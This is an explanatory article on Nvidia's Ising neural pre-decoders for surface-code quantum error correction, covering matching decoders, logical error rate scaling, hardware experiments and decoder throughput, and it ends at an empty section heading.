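# Nvidia's Ising decoders for quantum error correction

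## What a quantum error correction decoder does

On 14 April 2026 Nvidia released Ising, a family of open AI models for people who build quantum computers. Two of the models, Ising-Decoder-SurfaceCode-1-Fast and Ising-Decoder-SurfaceCode-1-Accurate, are for decoding, which means using an ordinary computer to work out from a stream of check results which errors have occurred in the quantum computer. Both are small neural networks, with about 0.91 and 1.8 million parameters respectively. They remove most of the errors and pass the rest to PyMatching, a conventional open-source decoder. In its announcement, Nvidia (2026) described the decoding as "up to 2.5x faster and 3x more accurate than traditional approaches". The family also includes Ising Calibration, a much larger vision-language model that interprets the output of experiments and helps engineers tune a quantum processor.

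According to Nvidia's technical post on the release, the weights, training framework and deployment recipes are open, so a hardware maker can retrain the decoding networks on its own machine's noise. The post compares these networks with PyMatching working alone. PyMatching is also the second half of Nvidia's pipeline, so the comparison is hard to judge without knowing what problem PyMatching solves and what slows it down.

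### Errors and parity checks

The state of a qubit is a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ of the two values that an ordinary bit can take. A bit flip, written X, swaps α and β. A phase flip, written Z, reverses the sign of β. Phase flips have no classical counterpart, but they are just as damaging, because quantum algorithms rely on terms of opposite sign cancelling. A Y error is a bit flip and a phase flip together. Measuring the checks described below turns any other small disturbance into an X, a Y, a Z or no error at all, so a decoder only has to consider these three errors.

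An ordinary computer can protect a bit by keeping several copies and reading them all. A quantum computer can't do this, because copying an unknown quantum state is impossible and reading a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1. A parity check avoids both problems by revealing only whether a group of qubits contains an even or odd number of flips, without revealing the information they encode.

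Different sets of errors can produce the same check results. The PyMatching documentation gives a small classical example with five bits in a row that should all be equal and four checks, each comparing two neighbours. If the second and fourth checks fail, either bits 3 and 4 have flipped or bits 1, 2 and 5 have, and the checks cannot distinguish between the two. A decoder has to choose the more likely explanation. If it chooses wrongly, the original errors and the "correction" together flip all five bits.

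### The surface code

The surface code does the same thing in two dimensions and for both kinds of flip. In the rotated version, which Nvidia's models are built for, d² data qubits sit on a d × d grid, and d² − 1 parity checks, or stabilizers, tile the grid like a chessboard. Half the stabilizers are X-type and react to Z errors, and the other half are Z-type and react to X errors. A Y error triggers both types. A patch with d = 5 has 25 data qubits and 24 stabilizers, of which 16 each check a square of four data qubits and 8 along the edges each check only two. Each stabilizer also needs an extra qubit, called an ancilla, to measure it, so the patch uses 49 physical qubits to store one logical qubit.

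The code distance d is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit without triggering any stabilizer. *Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for surface codes* (Chamberland, Olle and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the release, uses a layout in which Z errors on a whole column of data qubits flip the logical qubit's phase, and X errors on a whole row flip its value. Every stabilizer that can detect errors of that type shares an even number of qubits with the column or row, so none is triggered.

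A round measures all the stabilizers once. It takes six time steps: one to prepare the ancillas, four layers of two-qubit CNOT gates that transfer the parity of the data qubits to the ancillas, and one to measure the ancillas. Simulations with circuit-level noise include errors in every step. In the model that Chamberland and colleagues use, a two-qubit gate fails with probability p, leaving one of the fifteen possible two-qubit errors. An idle qubit suffers an X, Y or Z error with probability p, and preparations and measurements fail with probability 2p/3. At p = 0.003, roughly three in every thousand operations fail, but the share of stabilizer results that look wrong is well above p because each result depends on many operations.

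Larger patches have fewer logical errors only when p is below a threshold, which is near 0.007 for this kind of noise. Above the threshold, making the patch larger increases logical errors.

### Rounds and detection events

The ancillas are as noisy as the rest of the device, so a single odd parity is weak evidence of an error in the data qubits. Repeating the round many times shows when a stabilizer's result changes. Stabilizer i has a detection event in round k when its result, s(i, k), differs from its result in the previous round, s(i, k−1).

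In the d = 5 patch, the central data qubit is in row 3, column 3, written (3,3). It belongs to two X-type stabilizers, A and B. A covers the square up and to the left of (3,3), with (2,2) as the opposite corner. B covers the square down and to the right, with (4,4) as the opposite corner. In this example, a Z error hits (3,3) between the second and third rounds.

The error stays on the qubit, so stabilizers A and B both give 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on. Each result changes once, in round 3, so the record contains two detection events on neighbouring stabilizers.

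Now suppose all the data qubits are fine but the measurement of B is wrong in round 3, so B reads 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The result changes twice, which produces detection events on B in rounds 3 and 4. These events are separated in time, unlike the pair from a data error, which is usually separated in space. A data error can also separate the events in both space and time if it strikes a qubit in the middle of a round, after the qubit's gate with one stabilizer and before its gate with the other. One event then appears a round later than the other.

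### How a decoder can go wrong

Now suppose the record contains only one detection event, on B in round 3. Both patterns above produce a pair of events, so neither fits. But a chain of Z errors that reaches the top or bottom edge of the patch produces only one event, at its inner end, because data qubits in the top and bottom rows each belong to only one X-type stabilizer.

Z errors on (4,3) and (5,3) would make only B's parity odd. The stabilizer between them and the bottom edge contains both qubits, so its parity stays even. Z errors on (1,3), (2,3) and (3,3), which form a chain to the top edge, would also make only B's parity odd. The syndrome, the full record the decoder receives, is the same in both cases.

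If each data qubit fails with probability 0.003, two specific errors are about 330 times as likely as three specific errors. Four different pairs run off the bottom and seven different triples run off the top, which lowers the odds to about 190 to 1, so the decoder should choose the bottom. It can choose any of the four pairs, because any two of them differ by a product of Z-type stabilizers, and applying stabilizers doesn't change the encoded information. A decoder therefore only has to determine which of a few groups of equivalent errors occurred, not the exact errors.

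About once in 190 times, though, the three errors are what actually happened. The decoder then applies Z to (4,3) and (5,3), which together with the three real errors puts a Z on every qubit of column 3. All stabilizers return to even parity and later rounds show nothing unusual, but the logical qubit has undergone a phase flip, which is a logical error. Three physical errors caused it here. In general, a logical error on a distance-d patch with a good decoder takes at least d/2 physical errors, rounded up. Larger patches help because more physical errors must then occur in the right places, which is much less likely.

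### Decoding as a matching problem

*Sparse Blossom* (Higgott and Gidney, 2023) defines the task exactly. A vector e has one entry for each independent way the circuit can fail, set to 1 if that failure happened and 0 if it did not. A matrix H records which failures flip which detectors, where a detector is the entry in the record for one stabilizer in one round. A matrix L records which failures flip the logical qubit. The decoder receives s = He, with all arithmetic modulo 2. It must return a guess c with Hc = s, and it succeeds if Lc = Le. In a test where the patch only stores a qubit, the result that matters is therefore a single bit, which records whether the logical qubit was flipped.

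For the surface code, decoding becomes a graph problem. Each detector is a node, and an edge connects any two detectors that a single failure would flip. If a failure would flip only one detector, an edge connects that detector to the boundary. X and Z errors have separate graphs, each with two dimensions of space and one of time. Chamberland and colleagues sort the edges of each graph into 18 types, with 3 within a round, 4 between successive rounds of the same stabilizer, 5 diagonal and 6 at the boundary. These types and the formulas for their probabilities are the same at every code distance from 5 upwards. Often several faults in the circuit flip the same pair of detectors. The edge's probability is then the probability that an odd number of those faults happened, which for two faults with probabilities P₁ and P₂ is P₁ + P₂ − 2P₁P₂.

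Each edge has a weight w = log((1 − P)/P), so less likely failures have larger weights. The probability of a set of failures is a product over edges, so its logarithm is a constant minus the sum of the weights of the edges in the set. The most probable explanation is therefore the one with the smallest total weight. Chamberland and colleagues write the weight as −log P, which is nearly the same for rare failures. At P = 0.003, both formulas give 5.81, with a difference of 0.003. In the example above, the pair of errors has weight 11.6 and the triple has weight 17.4.

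The decoder then connects each detection event to another or to the boundary, choosing the set of paths through the graph with the lowest total weight. This method, called minimum-weight perfect matching, is the most widely used approach for surface codes.

The textbook solution computes the shortest path between every two detection events, builds a new graph with one edge per pair, and runs the blossom algorithm that Jack Edmonds published in 1965. Most of this work is wasted, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of events and nearly all pairs are too far apart to be partners. PyMatching's second version, by Higgott and Gidney, works directly on the original graph. It starts a region around every detection event and grows all the regions at the same speed. When two growing regions meet, the decoder pairs their events and freezes both regions. If a region reaches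 the boundary first, the decoder pairs its event with the boundary.

The difficult case is when a growing region hits a pair that has already frozen. The earlier pairing may have been a mistake, so the algorithm reopens it. The region that was hit starts to shrink, its partner starts to grow again, and the three regions form a tree. The search continues from this tree until every region in it has a partner. If two growing regions of the same tree meet, they close a cycle with an odd number of members, which the algorithm fuses into one region, called a blossom, before continuing. The final answer is an exact minimum. The algorithm is also fast, averaging 0.62 microseconds per round on a single processor core in Higgott and Gidney's measurements at p = 0.001 and d = 17.

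Even an exact minimum is not always the best decision. Matching finds the single most probable set of errors, but success depends on the total probability of all the sets on each side, as with the four pairs and seven triples above. *Optimal complexity correction of correlated errors in the surface code* (Fowler, 2013) gives an example on a distance-9 patch where the two disagree. Two detection events can connect to the boundaries through 6 errors in one way or 7 errors in 12 ways, and to each other through 7 errors in 35 ways. Joining them to each other is more likely to be correct when 35p⁷ exceeds p⁶ + 12p⁷, which happens when p is above 1/23. That is far above any error rate at which the code works, and Fowler argues that smaller examples need even higher rates. This weakness therefore has little effect in practice, but matching has another that matters more.

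### Correlated matching

In its ordinary, uncorrelated mode, PyMatching solves the X graph and the Z graph separately, as if bit flips and phase flips were independent. But a Y error is both a bit flip and a phase flip, so it appears in both graphs. If X, Y and Z errors are equally likely and a qubit is known to have had a bit flip, the error was either X or Y, so the chance that it also had a phase flip is one half instead of a fraction of a percent.

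Fowler's method exploits this by first matching both graphs as usual. Wherever the solution contains an isolated single edge in one graph, the method takes that error as established and lowers the weight of the corresponding edge in the other graph to −ln 0.5, or 0.69. It then matches again. In the ambiguous example above, a single Y among the errors could be enough to identify the true chain, since its X component would show up in the other graph and greatly reduce the true chain's weight. In Fowler's simulations with full circuit noise at p = 0.0001, going from distance 3 to distance 5 cut the logical error rate by a factor of about 95 with independent matching and 188 with correlated matching. The advantage compounds with distance and shrinks as p approaches the threshold.

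PyMatching's correlated mode works the same way but uses a more general rule to set the new weights. As Chamberland and colleagues describe it, a fault that triggers more than two detection events enters the graph as a pair of linked edges. Once the first pass has used one edge, the second pass gives the other its conditional probability, P(both)/P(first). This method is a heuristic, and Chamberland and colleagues found that giving it slightly wrong probabilities, estimated by a neural network, could produce fewer logical errors than giving it the true ones.

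Fowler expected the second pass to make decoding about twice as slow. In Nvidia's timings, the correlated mode takes 2.2 to 4.6 times as long as the uncorrelated one at distances 13 to 31. Paler and Fowler (2022), in *Pipelined correlated minimum weight perfect matching of the surface code*, later moved the reweighting into a separate stage before the general matching. This arrangement is easier to run in parallel, and they found that it left the logical error rate practically unchanged. A claim that a new decoder beats "matching" needs to specify the mode, since the two differ considerably in speed and accuracy.

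### Union-Find

Union-Find is the main alternative when speed is the priority. It also grows clusters outward from the detection events and merges two clusters when they touch. But a cluster stops growing once it contains an even number of events or reaches the boundary, because a valid correction then exists inside it. The decoder never shrinks regions, reopens pairs or forms blossoms. It reads off a correction within each cluster without checking whether it is the lowest-weight one.

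The Union-Find decoder's running time is almost proportional to the size of the problem, even in the worst case. Higgott and Gidney describe Union-Find as slightly less accurate than matching and say it can be viewed as an approximation of matching. Nvidia's networks do not depend on which decoder runs after them, so Union-Find can replace PyMatching in that role.

### How the running time grows

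Both algorithms do more work when there are more detection events. For matching, this is partly because each event needs a partner and partly because the events are closer together. When errors are rare, the events form small groups far apart, which PyMatching solves separately. As the events become denser, the groups merge, growing regions hit frozen pairs more often, and the trees and blossoms get larger, which adds a lot of work near the threshold.

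Chamberland and colleagues put the complexity of matching at O(s³), citing Edmonds's 1965 paper, and that of Union-Find at O(s), where s is the density of the syndrome (the share of its entries that are detection events). The cubic figure is reasonable as an upper bound, because Higgott and Gidney derive a worst-case running time for PyMatching of O(nq³ + mq²), with n nodes, m edges and q detection events, which is cubic in q for a patch of fixed size. But they say this bound is likely loose and very different from typical behaviour. They observed a running time that was almost linear in the number of nodes below threshold and grew as n to the power 1.32 above it.

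These measurements vary the size of the patch at a fixed error rate, while the cubic formula concerns density at a fixed size, so they do not quite refute it. Nvidia's own timings allow the direct comparison. The table gives the times, in microseconds per round, that Chamberland and colleagues report for PyMatching without a neural network in front of it.

| Distance | Mode | p = 0.003 | p = 0.006 | Increase |
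|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | uncorrelated | 3.38 | 9.97 | 2.9× |
| 21 | uncorrelated | 13.41 | 29.95 | 2.2× |
| 31 | uncorrelated | 28.78 | 91.06 | 3.2× |
| 13 | correlated | 9.14 | 21.51 | 2.4× |
| 21 | correlated | 49.75 | 92.27 | 1.9× |
| 31 | correlated | 133.31 | 270.83 | 2.0× |

Doubling p roughly doubles the density (slightly less, because two errors on the same stabilizer cancel). If decoding time scaled with the cube of the density, it would increase by a factor of nearly 8. It actually increases by a factor of 1.9 to 3.2, which for the uncorrelated mode corresponds to a power of about 1.2 to 1.7. Decoding time also grows less than cubically with the number of stabilizers. From distance 13 to distance 31, the number of stabilizers per round grows by a factor of 5.7, while the uncorrelated time per round grows by a factor of 8.5 at p = 0.003 and 9.1 at p = 0.006.

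Removing detection events speeds up PyMatching, as a pre-decoder requires, but by less than the cubic formula predicts. With an exponent of 1.5, halving the density of detection events makes matching 2.8 times faster, compared with 8 times under the cubic formula. The neural network's own running time reduces that smaller saving further.

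## From one error in a thousand to one in a trillion

Nvidia motivates its decoders with two error rates. The best quantum processors make an error about once in a thousand operations, and useful ones will need an error rate of one in a trillion or better. The first number is a physical error rate, the probability that an operation on physical qubits goes wrong. The second is a logical error rate, the probability that an encoded qubit is wrong after decoding. Hardware makers can close the billionfold gap without building gates that fail only once in a trillion operations, if physical error rates are low enough and patches large enough for error correction to cover the rest.

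### Physical error rates in 2025 and 2026

Processors are usually judged by their two-qubit gates, which are typically the hardest operations to perform accurately. Across a whole processor, the error rate for these gates is about one in a thousand. Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, noted that machines with many qubits had only recently reached 99.9% fidelity for two-qubit gates, an error rate of about 0.001. Two years later, the rate for a leading processor is similar. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, ran random two-qubit operations on unencoded qubits in Helios, Quantinuum's trapped-ion processor, and measured 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ errors per operation. Each operation can contain more than one two-qubit gate, so the error rate per gate is somewhat lower.

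The best gates outside a full processor have error rates about ten times lower than those in the best processors. In *Trapped-ion two-qubit gates with >99.99% fidelity without ground-state cooling*, Hughes, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) estimated an error of 8.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 12,000. To their knowledge, this was the lowest for any type of quantum computer. The previous best was about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Nvidia's figure of one error in a thousand is therefore fair for the best processor but too pessimistic for the best gate.

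The processor figure matters more here, because a round of error correction also involves storing, moving and measuring qubits. In Lavasani and colleagues' simulated error budget for Helios, two-qubit gates account for 43% of the noise that limits error correction. Another 36% comes from errors in stored qubits, mostly related to moving the ions, and 13% from measurements and resets that disturb neighbouring qubits.

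### Which algorithms need one in a trillion

The standard example of a useful but demanding algorithm is Shor's, which can break RSA encryption by factoring large numbers. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) estimates that a machine with fewer than a million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in less than a week. The estimate assumes a gate error rate of 0.001 and rounds of one microsecond. The computation uses 1,399 logical qubits and about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, spread over about 9.2 runs. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit when two others are both 1.

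That makes about 700 million Toffoli gates per run. If each of the 1,399 logical qubits has to survive each of those steps, a run has about 10¹² opportunities to fail. At a logical error rate of 10⁻¹² per qubit and step, a run would average about one error, so most runs would fail. At 10⁻¹³, about nine in ten would succeed. One in a trillion is therefore the right order of magnitude for factoring, though the "or better" in Nvidia's figure is necessary.

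The required error rate also depends on whether it is measured per Toffoli step or per round. A week contains 6 × 10¹¹ rounds of one microsecond, so each Toffoli step lasts up to about 90 rounds, and the requirement per round could be nearly 100 times stricter than the requirement per step.

Not every application needs an error rate this low. A megaquop machine can reliably run a million quantum operations, and a teraquop machine can run a trillion. Google Quantum AI says many applications need error rates below 10⁻¹⁰, and Chamberland and colleagues target 10⁻¹⁰ for moderate-sized algorithms.

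### The threshold and the scaling formula

For an odd distance d, the smallest set of physical errors that can defeat a good decoder has (d + 1)/2 members, and the probability of any particular set of that size is roughly p^((d+1)/2). The number of such sets also grows with d, by a roughly constant factor for each extra error. Chamberland and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximation for the logical error rate p_L:

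p_L ≈ c₁ · d · (c₂p)^((d+1)/2)

They fitted the constants to simulations with uncorrelated PyMatching and obtained c₁ = 0.01938 and c₂ = 116.95. c₂ accounts for the number of ways to add another error to a chain, and the factor d roughly accounts for the number of places where a chain can lie.

Increasing the distance from d to d + 2 multiplies the logical error rate by about c₂p, so below the threshold the rate falls exponentially as d grows. The threshold is the value of p at which c₂p equals 1 and the extra ways to fail cancel the benefit of a larger patch. The fitted c₂ gives a threshold of 0.0086 instead of about 0.007, so the formula probably underestimates the logical error rate when p is close to the threshold.

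For p = 0.001, c₂p is 0.117. A distance of 25 gives a logical error rate of 3.7 × 10⁻¹³, which meets the target of 10⁻¹², while a distance of 23 gives 2.9 × 10⁻¹². At distance 25, one logical qubit takes 1,249 physical qubits, including ancillas.

For p = 0.003, c₂p is 0.351, so each step in distance helps much less. A distance of 51 gives 1.5 × 10⁻¹², which is still above one in a trillion. A distance of 53 gives 5.4 × 10⁻¹³ and needs 5,617 physical qubits, 4.5 times as many as for p = 0.001.

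The table applies the formula to four physical error rates. The last two columns show how much more accurate a decoder would have to be than uncorrelated PyMatching to reduce the distance by 2, and how many qubits that would save.

| p | Distance for 10⁻¹² | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Accuracy gain needed to reduce d by 2 | Qubits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 11 | 241 | 38× | 80 |
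| 0.001 | 25 | 1,249 | 2.9× | 192 |
| 0.0015 | 31 | 1,921 | 2.6× | 240 |
| 0.003 | 53 | 5,617 | 1.5× | 416 |

At p = 0.006, the higher of the two rates in Nvidia's timings, the formula gives a distance of more than 160 and over 50,000 physical qubits.

All of these distances are extrapolated. Nobody can check a logical error rate of 10⁻¹² by direct simulation, because seeing a handful of failures would take trillions of trials. Nvidia's simulations stop at distance 31, and at p = 0.003 even the logical error rates for that distance are extrapolated. The formula also assumes that errors at different places and times are independent, which is only approximately true of real devices.

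The number of physical qubits per logical qubit also depends on the encoding, not only on the formula. At 1,249 each, Gidney's 1,399 logical qubits would take about 1.7 million physical qubits, but his total estimate is less than a million, partly because he stores idle logical qubits in yoked surface codes. These add shared parity checks across several patches so that each patch can be smaller. In 2019, Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that the same task would take 20 million physical qubits under the same hardware assumptions, including gate quality, so the 95% reduction came from changes to the algorithm and the encoding. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, worked out how to run the algorithm on half a million atomic qubits divided among modules.

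### What a more accurate decoder is worth

Nvidia's headline claim is that the Accurate model reduces the logical error rate threefold at distance 31 and p = 0.003. If the same gain holds at larger distances, it lowers the required distance at p = 0.003 from 53 to 51, which shrinks the patch by 7%, from 5,617 physical qubits to 5,201. Reaching distance 49 would take a fourfold gain. At p = 0.001, a threefold gain is just enough to lower the distance from 25 to 23, which reduces the qubit count by 15%, while a gain of 2.9 would leave the distance at 25.

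These jumps occur because the distances in the formula go up in steps of 2. Without the steps, the saving would hardly depend on p. The required distance is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the target, so a threefold gain, which relaxes the target by a factor of 3, reduces the distance by about ln 3/ln 10¹², or 4%. The number of qubits grows as d², so it falls by about 8%.

The gain may grow with distance instead of staying at a factor of three, because a better decoder can also lower c₂. Correlated matching's advantage grows in this way. If the threefold gain at distance 31 came entirely from a lower c₂, it would be 5.6-fold at distance 49. That distance would then meet the target at p = 0.003, with 15% fewer qubits than PyMatching alone needs. But the gains Nvidia simulated at this error rate don't grow steadily with distance, so there is little reason to count on the larger saving.

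Lower physical error rates help far more. Halving p from 0.003 to 0.0015 reduces the required distance from 53 to 31 and the number of physical qubits by two thirds. *Mind the gaps* (2025), a paper on the obstacles to useful quantum computing, argues on similar grounds for exploring new ways of building qubits that would substantially lower gate errors. A decoder can't substitute for lower error rates, but it can make a given machine somewhat smaller. A large computer would have hundreds or thousands of logical qubits, so saving 7% of its physical qubits would still save a lot of hardware.

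Chamberland and colleagues use a version of this argument in the opposite direction, to justify a variant of their smallest network that runs faster but makes slightly more errors. For a target of 10⁻¹⁰ at p = 0.001, the formula requires distance 21, and they calculate that a decoder would have to be 4.39 times worse than PyMatching before the distance rose to 23. The margin is that wide partly because distance 21 gives an error rate 4.39 times lower than the target. A decoder 1.8 times better than PyMatching would bring the distance down to 19, so the same example could also be used to argue for accuracy. Still, most small changes in accuracy don't change the size of the machine.

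### Experiments below the threshold

Until August 2024, the claim that larger surface-code patches have fewer logical errors rested mainly on theory and simulation. That month, Google Quantum AI provided the first clear experimental confirmation by comparing the logical error rates of patches of distance 3, 5 and 7 on a 105-qubit superconducting processor. Researchers usually measure the improvement with the suppression factor Λ, which is the logical error rate at distance d divided by the rate at distance d + 2. *Surface code scaling on heavy-hex superconducting quantum processors* (2025) explains that exponential suppression requires Λ to stay above 1 and roughly constant as the distance grows.

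Google measured Λ = 2.14 ± 0.02, with a logical error rate of 0.143% per round at distance 7. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. In Nvidia's formula, Λ is roughly 1/(c₂p), so Λ = 2.14 corresponds to a p of about 0.004. This is one reason to give Nvidia's results at p = 0.003 more weight than those at 0.001 for present superconducting machines.

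Google's team estimated that a logical error rate of 10⁻⁶ would take a distance-27 code with 1,457 physical qubits. If Λ stayed at 2.14, reaching 10⁻¹² would take distance 63 and about 7,900 physical qubits. The team also calculated that halving the physical error rate would lower the distance-27 code's logical error rate by four orders of magnitude.

The experiment also shows roughly how much decoder accuracy matters on real hardware. The figure of 2.14 comes from a neural-network decoder. With an ensemble of correlated matching decoders, the same data gave Λ = 2.04 and a logical error rate of 0.171% at distance 7. Extrapolated to a logical error rate of 10⁻¹², these values of Λ imply distance 63 for the neural network and 67 for the matching ensemble, so the neural network would need about 12% fewer qubits. This saving is of the same order as the one from the formula, although small errors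 in Λ shift both distances.

A more serious problem with extrapolating so far is that the logical error rate may stop falling as the code gets larger. Google's team also ran a repetition code, which corrects only one kind of flip but reaches much lower logical error rates with few qubits. The rate fell exponentially up to about distance 15, then levelled off at about 10⁻¹⁰ per round because of bursts of errors. These struck about once an hour, affected around 30 neighbouring qubits and died away over about 400 microseconds. The team didn't know what caused them. An earlier processor had levelled off at about 10⁻⁶ because of high-energy impacts, which a change to the chip's design mitigated, so the new floor may also be fixable. It is 100 times higher than Nvidia's target, and until it is fixed, neither a larger patch nor a decoder built for independent errors can be relied on to get below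 it.

Other hardware has since shown the same kind of scaling. *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025) reports that a distance-5 surface code on neutral atoms had 2.14 times fewer errors per round than a distance-3 code, in a test of only four rounds. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports falling logical error rates on selected rectangular patches of an IBM superconducting processor.

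These experiments store a logical qubit, which is easier than computing with it. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) presents simulations of three logical gates at different code distances. At the chip's present error rates, larger patches don't give a clear benefit, but all three gates improve clearly with distance when the physical error rates are halved.

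The strongest result so far came from Helios in October 2026, using colour codes, a different family from the surface code, at distances 3, 5 and 7. Lavasani and colleagues measured logical error rates of 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ per round, so each step in distance reduced errors by a factor of about 12. The Live Science journalist Hughes (2026) reported in *A new record in quantum error correction* that the lowest of these rates was a record. That rate is nearly 300 times lower than Google's at the same distance, and the patch used only 73 qubits. At distance 5, random two-qubit operations on encoded qubits had an error rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, about 13 times lower than the same operations without encoding.

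If a Λ of 12 held at larger distances, reaching an error rate of 10⁻¹² would take distance 21 and about 660 physical qubits. This estimate is very uncertain because the distance-7 figure is based on three failures in 29,000 trials of 20 rounds each. But it could be off by a lot and still be below Google's 7,900 qubits. The difference comes mainly from hardware that is further below its threshold.

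The Helios team decoded its data after the experiment. Google's team also tested a decoder in real time, on a distance-5 patch of a second processor with 72 qubits, where each round took 1.1 microseconds. The decoder was a specialised version of the algorithm in PyMatching, running in parallel on a workstation. It finished 63 microseconds after the last measurement on average, and this delay didn't grow in runs of up to a million rounds, so no backlog built up. Gidney's factoring estimate allows 10 microseconds for the whole control system to react. The faster decoder was also less accurate, with a logical error rate of 0.35% per round, against 0.269% for a neural network that decoded the same data afterwards at 24 microseconds per round.

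Decoders for trapped-ion processors can be far slower. Lavasani and colleagues timed two neural decoders on an Nvidia H100 GPU at 0.22 to 0.52 milliseconds per round, about ten times faster than the trapped-ion processor Helios produces its measurements. Google's processor completes more than 450 rounds in half a millisecond.

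## Why a decoder must keep pace with the quantum computer

A decoder's speed can mean its throughput, which is how many rounds it decodes per second, or its latency, which is the time between the last measurement and the answer. A decoder can have high throughput despite long latency, just as a factory can turn out a car every minute even if each car takes a day to build. Google's real-time decoder kept up with its processor even though its answers came about 57 rounds after the last measurement.

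Latency and throughput are easy to confuse. *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) sets a strict one-microsecond limit on latency for superconducting processors because a round takes that long, but the limit really applies to throughput. A computation can tolerate a latency of many rounds, with some drawbacks, but it slows to a halt if throughput is too low.

### Why some gates have to wait

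A quantum computer rarely has to apply a correction physically. If the decoder finds an X error on a logical qubit, the control software can record it and flip the qubit's measurement result at the end. This running record of X, Y and Z errors is called the Pauli frame. Clifford gates include the CNOT, the Hadamard gate (which turns bit flips into phase flips and vice versa) and the S gate (which multiplies β by i). They turn any combination of X, Y and Z errors into another such combination, so the software only has to update its record after each gate.

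Decoding can wait until the end of any experiment that only stores a qubit or uses only Clifford gates. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate a circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum algorithm needs at least one other kind of gate.

The usual choice is the T gate, which multiplies β by e^(iπ/4). If an unnoticed X error has already swapped α and β, the gate puts this phase on the wrong term. Since TX = e^(−iπ/4) SXT, the result is the intended T gate followed by a bit flip and an unwanted S gate. The Pauli frame can record the flip but not the S. *Quantum Error Correction for Quantum Memories* (Terhal, 2013) recommends correcting the S right away, because later gates can spread it to other qubits and make it harder to undo.

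On the surface code, the machine has to decide at every T gate whether to apply a further gate, even when there has been no error. It first prepares another logical qubit in a "magic state", the state a T gate produces from an equal combination of 0 and 1. It then links the two qubits with a CNOT, measures one of them and applies an S gate to the other only if the result calls for it. An uncorrected flip would reverse the result, so the machine has to decode all the rounds that affect the measurement before it knows whether to apply the S gate, though it can decode later rounds afterwards. Toffoli gates raise the same problem.

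### The backlog argument

The quantum computer has to keep measuring stabilizers while it waits for the decoder, because its logical qubits would otherwise decay. The decoder has to process these extra rounds of measurements before the next T gate.

Terhal showed that if decoding a round of syndrome data takes longer than measuring one, the backlog grows exponentially with the number of gates that depend on one another. Let f be the decoding time divided by the measurement time, so that f is above 1 when the decoder is too slow. If the decoder has D₁ bits left to process when the computation reaches a T gate, the machine generates another fD₁ bits while the decoder works through them. The next T gate has to wait until those are processed, which takes long enough to generate f²D₁ bits, and so on.

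Suppose a round takes one microsecond to measure and two to decode, so f = 2, and the first wait is 13 microseconds. The machine measures 13 more rounds in that time, so the next wait is 26 microseconds and the one after that is 52. After 20 gates the wait is about 14 seconds, and after 40 it is more than five months. If the decoder is only 10% too slow, the wait grows more slowly but still passes a year after 300 gates. With uncorrelated PyMatching at distance 13 and p = 0.003, f would be 3.38 and the wait after 20 gates would be nearly six days.

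A stored qubit doesn't have this problem because nothing has to wait for the decoder. With f = 2, the decoder takes two hours to process each hour of data, however long the experiment runs.

Chamberland and colleagues use a version of the argument that includes the time T_l it takes to send measurements to the decoder. It comes from an earlier paper on neural pre-decoders, by Chamberland, Goncalves and colleagues (2022), *Techniques for combining fast local decoders with global decoders under circuit-level noise*. If a round takes T_s to measure and c to decode, then f = c/T_s. With r rounds to decode before the first gate, the wait at the jth gate simplifies to

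T_j = r · T_s · f^j + T_l · (f^j − 1)/(f − 1)

Each wait is f times the previous one plus T_l. If f is below 1, the wait settles at T_l/(1 − f), so a decoder that barely keeps up still causes long delays. In the 2022 paper's example, T_s is 1.4 microseconds and T_l is 20 microseconds. If the decoder took 1 microsecond per round, the wait would settle at 70 microseconds. If it took 1.3, the wait would settle at 280. At exactly 1.4, the wait would grow by 20 microseconds at every gate.

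### Decoding windows in parallel

A decoder that must produce corrections during the computation can't wait for the complete record, so it works on a window of recent rounds. A detection event near the end of the window may belong with one the machine hasn't measured yet, so the decoder keeps its corrections only in the older part of the window, the commit region. It uses the newer part, the buffer region, as context and decodes it again in the next window. A buffer of d rounds is enough, since only a very long chain of errors could cross it.

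If a correction path runs from the commit region into the buffer, the decoder cuts it at the boundary and adds an artificial detection event there for the next window to resolve. Each window depends on the one before, so the decoder has to finish a window in the time the machine takes to measure one commit region. Decoding time per round rises with code distance while the machine's round time stays fixed, so every decoder falls behind once patches are large enough. For this reason, Skoric, Browne and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Parallel window decoding enables scalable fault tolerant quantum computation* that the leading plan for quantum computing was not scalable.

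They put buffers on both sides of the commit region, so that windows no longer have to wait for their predecessors. At distance 13, each window in the first pass covers 39 rounds: 13 to commit and a 13-round buffer on each side. The windows are 13 rounds apart, which leaves 39 unsettled rounds between one commit region and the next. A second pass decodes these gaps, using the artificial events from both sides. It needs no buffers because the rounds on either side are already settled. Separate decoders can process all the windows in a pass at the same time.

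Tan, Zhang and colleagues independently proposed a similar scheme in *Scalable surface code decoders with parallelization in time* (2022). In their version, neighbouring commit regions meet at a single round, so the second pass reconciles only that round. Using matching inside each window, they found a threshold of 0.68%, compared with 0.70% for decoding the whole record at once. Skoric and colleagues found no measurable loss of accuracy, and their decoder ran more than ten times faster with 16 parallel processes. The number of processors needed depends on the code distance and the speed of the hardware, but not on the length of the computation.

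This scheme cuts paths at a boundary, which requires an explicit list of likely errors. PyMatching and Nvidia's networks both produce such a list, but a decoder that only outputs whether the logical qubit flipped would need changes. According to *Design of a Quantum Error Correction Decoder Exploiting Temporal Parallelism* (2026), the scheme is also awkward to build in hardware because several decoders share the same data and finish at different times.

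### How many decoders it takes

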